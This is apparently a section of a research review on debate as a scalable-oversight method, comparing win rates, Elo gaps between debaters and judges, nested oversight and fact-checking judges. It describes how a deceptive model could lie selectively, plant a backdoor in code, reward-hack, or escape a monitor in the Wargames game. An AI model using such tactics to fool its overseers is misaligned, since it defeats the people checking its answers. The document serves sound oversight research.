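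Even a gap in information can be hard to close if the judge can't verify the evidence. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two models that could see an image argued about it before a judge that could not. The debaters could describe the image but not show the judge any part of it. The paper warns that an eloquent model can lead the judge to a false conclusion by describing things that aren't there. An equally capable opponent can object, but the judge still can't check either description against the image.

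The table compares the experiments for which a win rate or its equivalent is available.

| Experiment | Debaters | What the judge lacked | Honest side won | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | The story, apart from quotations | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Language models | The story, apart from quotations | 88% | 60% with no help |
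| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | Language models | The story, apart from quotations | 76% | 48% with no help |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Two AI advisers | Knowledge of the subject | 70.1% | 60.0% with consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Two copies of one model | Knowledge of the subject | 57.6% | 48.8% with consultancy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two different models | Expertise | 49.2% | 19.6% with the question alone |

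The honest side did best where it had quotations, but the tasks, judges and debaters also differed, so the table can't show how much of the difference the quotations caused. The last row needs particular care because judges who read the debate chose between two answers, while those who saw only the question had more than two.

### Problems that the judge can see in full

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier Google DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues, extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate still beat consultancy, but on tasks with no hidden text it did not consistently beat asking the weak judge directly. Khan and colleagues had found the same in a few tests without hidden text, although their judge in those tests was the same model as the debaters rather than a weaker one.

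Beating consultancy is a low bar in these experiments, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge would be right 65% of the time alone, but believes the consultant 80% of the time, whether the consultant is right or wrong. Because the consultant is right only half the time, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%. If debate leaves the judge at 65%, it beats consultancy by 15 percentage points but doesn't improve on the judge working alone.

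The 2024 study suggests one reason for the weak results: language models get a lot of practice answering questions during training, but probably very little judging debates critically. If that is right, a judge trained for the job might do better. Another possible reason is that a judge who can't follow the subject has no basis for choosing between the arguments. Jiang and colleagues assume in their theory that a judge with no ability at the task picks between two defended answers at random, and their own judges did about as well as chance.

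The best evidence that debate can help with a gap in reasoning ability comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of a model solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule behind some patterns of coloured squares and producing the next pattern exactly.

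The comparison was also fairer than usual because the solver defended its own solution in both conditions, so the lone consultant never had to argue for a solution it had reason to think was wrong. The study measured the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
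|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for the model it was judging, but debate still improved its verdicts. A critic can help a weaker judge by finding a small counterexample, such as an input on which a program fails or an example that a proposed rule gets wrong. The judge can then check the counterexample without having to search for it.

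In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often. This suggests they had not just become stricter, since stricter judges would have rejected more correct solutions too. The distinction matters because consultancy makes judges more inclined to approve, and macro-F1 can rise just because a judge approves less often. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves 90% of them at random scores about 0.40, while one who approves half at random scores 0.50.

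But the gain depends on the models. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found no meaningful advantage for debate over consultancy on programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, whether GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. In the later study's two unsuccessful pairings, the judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. They reported the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish when debate works, as the later study acknowledges.

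As in the equal-capability argument, the solver and the critic in these debates were the same model, but neither had to defend a known falsehood. The errors were honest mistakes, and the critic was free to say that there weren't any. The same was true of the self-play experiment by Kenton and colleagues. In that experiment, debate training reduced reward hacking (learning to win high marks for bad solutions) compared with training in which a judge graded the solver without a critic. Kenton and colleagues caution that tasks involving value judgements or disputed answers may behave differently, and that checking becomes much harder when a critic has to derive the answer independently instead of pointing to one faulty step.

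### A debater who has been told to lie

In the experiments with assigned answers, the dishonest debater argues for a wrong answer because it was assigned one. This makes the debates easy to score, but it probably also makes the debater a weaker liar than a model that deceives without being told to.

Two copies of the same model may not be equally capable of arguing for honest and dishonest answers, partly because developers train commercial models to be truthful. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that such models often refuse to argue for incorrect answers. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument because they worried that the debaters would drift towards the same position and express it in different words. If only the dishonest copy is reluctant, the two aren't equally capable in their roles, even though they have the same weights, and the honest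 side's win rate will be too high.

A debater assigned to lie also has to defend the wrong answers the experimenters wrote down, including some that nobody could defend well. A deceptive model could instead look for a falsehood with a good supporting argument and prepare that argument in advance. It could also build a flaw into its own work, such as a backdoor in a 50,000-line program. It would already have the backdoor's location, while a copy that had not seen its reasoning would have to search for it.

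The judge has an unrealistic advantage too, because one of the two answers is always wrong and the judge knows it. Outside the laboratory, most answers may be honest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a critic and judge together catch 88% of lies but wrongly flag 5% of honest answers. Out of 1,000 answers, they would flag about 50 honest ones and usually the one lie, so fewer than 2% of the flagged answers would be lies. An experiment in which half of all answers are wrong would not reveal this problem.

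Assigning the answers has an advantage over waiting for honest mistakes. A debater who has to defend a wrong answer will at least look for misleading evidence, while a model that hasn't noticed its mistake has no reason to steer attention away from it. The judge's errors then show which kinds of misleading evidence are persuasive. But neither design tests a model that hides its intentions from its developers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiment, where they assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They expect both debate and their collaborative alternative to be vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model.

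A developer could get closer by training the dishonest side to win, as Arnesen and colleagues did. Few researchers have done this, and the results could be worse than those for untrained debaters. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that, on hard-to-verify questions, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate.

### What an average win rate leaves out

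An average accuracy of 88%, like that of Khan and colleagues' human judges, could mean that the liar's wins are scattered at random across questions, in which case a majority verdict over several debates would remove most of them. It could also mean that the liar always wins on the same 12% of questions, in which case more debates wouldn't help.

Who chooses when to lie matters even more. An assigned liar has to lie on every question, and out of 1,000 questions it wins on 120 and loses on 880. A deceptive model that could predict which 120 those were would lie only on them. It would then win every debate in which it lied, even against an opponent with the same weights. A developer can't learn from the average win rate alone how close a model is to being able to predict which lies will win.

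Even a perfect score would leave some of this doubt. If the honest side won all 200 debates, the true rate of successful lies could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That might be good enough for grading homework, but it would be far too high for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, any one of which could do serious harm.

The experiment also tested only the lies that its human debaters thought of, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* acknowledges that they may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early. The honest side won 84% of the debates in the experiment, but such a strategy could make it lose at equilibrium. The judges also started with no strong opinions about the stories for the liar to exploit.

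In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The increase was smaller in the 2024 Google DeepMind study, which also rated models by having stronger ones debate weaker ones.

All the debates between models were short. Carro and colleagues allowed each side 300 words, and Jiang and colleagues stopped after five turns. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, because almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. This is convenient for developers, since one critique is cheaper to run than a full debate. But the equal-capability argument depends on the later turns, where a liar has to defend one falsehood with another and an equally capable opponent challenges each one until they reach a claim the judge can check.

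Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that models' accuracy declines after a few turns of argument, so longer debates between current models might not test this either. If both copies lose track of the argument by the fifth turn, that alone could be why a lie survives to the tenth.

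## How much inequality between debaters can debate tolerate?

When both debaters are copies of one model, the honest side's win rate shows how much being right helps against an equal opponent. A developer who can't guarantee equality also needs to know how fast that rate falls as the liar becomes more capable than the honest debater. Doubly-efficient debate protects the honest side in theory even against a liar with unlimited computing power, but free-form debate has no such guarantee. Kovařík and Carey expected stronger debaters to win even in situations that favour their weaker opponents.

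### The honest side's head start

In the Elo system, the stronger player's expected score depends only on its rating lead and rises as that lead grows. If there are no draws, the expected score is the player's chance of winning.

| Lead in points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) rated each debater separately on arguing for correct and incorrect answers. The ratings for correct answers were higher. Arguing for the correct answer therefore gives a debater an advantage, measurable in rating points, that a stronger opponent arguing for an incorrect answer has to overcome.

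The honest side's win rate against an equally skilled liar gives a rough estimate of its head start. If it wins a share p of the debates, the head start is 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points. The next table assumes that a liar's extra skill simply subtracts from this head start, and shows how the honest side would then do in three of the experiments with matched debaters.

| Experiment | Head start | Equal debaters | Liar 100 points stronger | 200 points stronger | 400 points stronger |
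|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 346 | 88% | 80% | 70% | 42% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | 200 | 76% | 64% | 50% | 24% |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 53 | 58% | 43% | 30% | 12% |

On this estimate, debate has no sharp breaking point. It tolerates a large gap in capability if the honest debater can show the judge quotations, but hardly any gap otherwise. However, nobody ran these unequal debates, and the honest debater's head start may not stay fixed. Khan and colleagues found that it grew as debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging if both debaters improve together but doesn't show what happens if only the liar improves.

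### Debates against a much stronger model

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, had eleven models of very different strength debate one another on 50 exam questions. The paper's goal was a harder test of language models, not a test of oversight, but its results bear directly on unequal debaters. In each debate, one model defended the official answer, and the other proposed and defended a different one. Each pair debated every question twice, switching roles the second time, and GPT-4o judged without seeing the official answer.

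The small model Llama 3.1 8B won only 22% of its debates against the much larger DeepSeek V3 when it defended the correct answer, and 12% when it argued against it. These rates put it about 220 Elo points behind when it was right and 346 behind when it was wrong. If the effects of skill and being right add, the difference in skill was worth about 283 points and being right only about 63. Mistral 7B, an even weaker model, won just 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 when it had the correct answer.

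The 63-point figure is very uncertain, because the difference between 22% and 12% is five debates out of 50 and could easily be chance. The judge also had instructions to pick the more convincing side rather than work out the correct answer, which helped the better arguer. But the defender of the correct answer won any debate still unresolved after five rounds. The experiment is still good evidence that a large gap in skill can outweigh the advantage of being right, at least in free-form debate with a judge who rewards persuasiveness.

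### Strengthening one player at a time

An extension of the 2018 digit game varied the two players' strength separately. The proposer named what an image showed and revealed some of its 36 squares to support that answer. The critic revealed squares chosen to lower the judge's confidence in that answer. The judge, a small neural network, saw four squares in all. Each player chose at random among its k best moves, so it played perfectly at k = 1 and badly when k was large. Kovařík and Carey had made a similar suggestion in 2019, to run one debating program with two different computing budgets.

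A stronger critic made the proposer slightly more likely to name the right answer. This held for all six sets of images when each player moved once, and for five of the six when each moved twice. But while a stronger proposer made the judge better at identifying the image from the squares, a stronger critic made the judge worse at it, since half the squares came from a player trying to undermine the proposer's answer.

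If a developer can't make the players equal, this is a weak reason to prefer a critic that is too strong over one that is too weak. It is weak because the effect was small, the proposer usually named the right answer, and neither player was told to lie. The critic can also become too strong, as it did in the self-play experiment by Kenton and colleagues before they limited the length of its critiques.

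### A weaker judge facing two stronger debaters

Engels and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure how oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. They studied four games in which an overseer plays against a system that tries to defeat oversight.

- In Mafia, five villagers are the overseers. They talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseen model alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input. The overseer inspects the code.
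- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates and decides after five rounds whether the AI has escaped.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge is the overseer, and both debaters count as the system overseen.

The study's Debate game therefore measures a gap between the judge and the debaters, not between the honest debater and the liar.

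As a measure of general capability, Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They then played every overseer against every overseen model to get the ratings for each role. Finally, they fitted a curve that predicts the role rating from the general rating g:

- below a threshold g₁, the role rating is flat, because the model can't really play the game;
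- between g₁ and a second threshold g₂, it rises by α points for each point of general rating;
- above g₂, it is flat again, because more capability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses.

If α is 0.5, for example, a model that gains 100 general points gains 50 in that role. The researchers used a simpler curve where the data had no flat part.

In Debate, the judge's rating rose with its general capability on three of the four sets of questions, while the debaters' rating stayed roughly flat. Engels and colleagues call this promising because a specialised judge might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. But they also say that a flat rating is expected when two opponents compete. When both debaters improve, the honest one's gain offsets the liar's. If only the liar improved, nothing would offset its gain, so the flat rating is not evidence that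 debate can tolerate unequal debaters.

The study's best-known figures concern nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for a gap of 400 general points between the first overseer and the final system.

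| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites debate's success rate as the highest of the four games. The comparison favors debate, because a judge who guesses randomly between two answers is right half the time, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. Debate's success rate is 51.7%, less than two percentage points above chance.

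The estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so a gap of 400 requires at least one model outside that range. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue without flattening.

### When the judge can check only a few facts

A judge weaker than the debaters might compensate by checking some of their claims. In a small experiment with Llama models, however, a little checking made the judge worse.

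Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, so the facts could not be in any model's training data. Each of the 106 questions had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B with access to the descriptions debated each question three times, for 318 debates in total. The judge, either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, could not read the descriptions. It could check a limited number of factual claims with an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model that had the text and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

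| Claims the judge could check | Liar's win rate, 70B judge | Liar's win rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

With the 70B judge, the liar won about six debates when the judge could check nothing and about 30 when it could check two claims. The liar's win rate also rose with the 8B judge, but less clearly. When the judge could check 20 claims, the liar won none of 39 debates. This is weak evidence that plenty of checking solves the problem, since the liar's true win rate could still be up to about 7%.

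The transcripts suggest two explanations. About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes came from the oracle rejecting a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't say whether anyone had disputed it. The oracle answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", and the honest debater lost credibility. This is partly a fault in the experiment, though human fact-checkers can make the same mistake.

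About 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes instead came from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and then trusting the liar's conclusion. Confirming one statement is only weak evidence for a debater's whole case. Recursive debate reduces this danger by letting the opponent choose the disputed claim, provided the opponent is capable enough to choose one that matters.

The very low error rate without any checking also calls for caution. The judge knew nothing about the fictional worlds, so it must have been responding to how the arguments looked. In the sample question, the correct answer cites specific figures and the wrong one cites none, but a more skilful liar would make some up. Replacing the 70B judge with the 8B one made the liar about ten times as likely to win, even though the debaters were equal throughout.

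### How anyone would know that a gap exists

A developer can compare two debaters by having them argue the same questions twice, swapping sides in between because some answers are easier to defend than others. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) averages a debater's win rate over both sides and counts that debater as the more persuasive if the average is above 50%.

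They used the method to rate different debating instructions given to one model. In one run, instructions to argue rationally reached an average rating above 750, while deliberately inept ones stayed below 300. A gap of 450 points implies that the higher-rated debater has a 93% chance of winning, even though both debaters have the same weights. Instructions to deceive overtook the rational ones in the last two of the 20 rounds of selection.

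Averaging over both sides doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers, so a developer could use it on questions that nobody can check. But the average doesn't show whether the correct side tends to win. If models X and Y debate many questions and swap sides, all three cases below produce the same average.

| Case | X wins when right | X wins when wrong | X's average | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
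| Truth usually wins | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Truth makes no difference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lies usually win | 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Only someone who knows the answers can tell these cases apart. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) directly measure whether a model does better by telling the truth or by lying. Their score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the true answer when a model argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that instead. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29, so the model does better by telling the truth. They acknowledge that the measure depends on models lying realistically when asked to, and that a method that scores well may work only where the true answers are available.

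Developers could measure the gap in ability between two debaters on questions with known answers and assume that it is the same elsewhere. This assumption may fail because the debaters might be evenly matched on school mathematics, for example, while one knows far more about designing proteins. If people can't check claims about protein design, developers won't be able to measure the larger gap there.

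General test scores are a poor measure of debating ability. Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions themselves, which raised its score from 50% to 82%. It then won only 46% of its debates against the original version. Against DeepSeek V3, it became slightly better at defending correct answers, but its win rate when attacking them fell from 12% to 6%. It had memorised answers without learning to argue about them. Carro and colleagues used public leaderboards to establish that their debaters were more capable than their judges, and they describe this measure as limited.

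In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the model behind the gpt-oss critic could solve 68% of the programming problems and the judge's model 59%, yet the critic was slightly worse than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A developer who compared only their ability to solve problems would have expected the critic to help.

### The deception that an average rating misses

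A rating compresses many different contests into one number. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) calls this Elo's central limitation, because Elo assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. That assumption is false in rock-paper-scissors, so the ratings are useless there. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which one player usually beats both of its rivals, but Elo gives it the same rating as one of them.

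Even very strong real programs can have such blind spots. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a Go program that defeats human professionals. The adversary loses to most amateurs, but it beats KataGo even when KataGo searches far enough ahead to be clearly superhuman. It wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo that extensive self-play had not removed.

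A liar could be weaker than the honest debater on average and still have one deception that the honest debater never sees through. Suppose two debaters are otherwise evenly matched, and the deception turns a certain loss into a certain win on one question in 1,000. The liar's average win rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, or less than one Elo point, which is too small for a rating based on a few hundred debates to detect.

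A developer could search for such weaknesses by training a new liar against a fixed copy of the honest debater, much as the Go researchers did with KataGo. Finding a weakness would prove that the debater is vulnerable, but a failed search wouldn't prove that it has none. The Go researchers could also confirm that KataGo had lost by counting the score at the end of each game. A debate's overseers may have no way to check the answer to a question, in which case they couldn't tell a successful lie from a win for the honest side.
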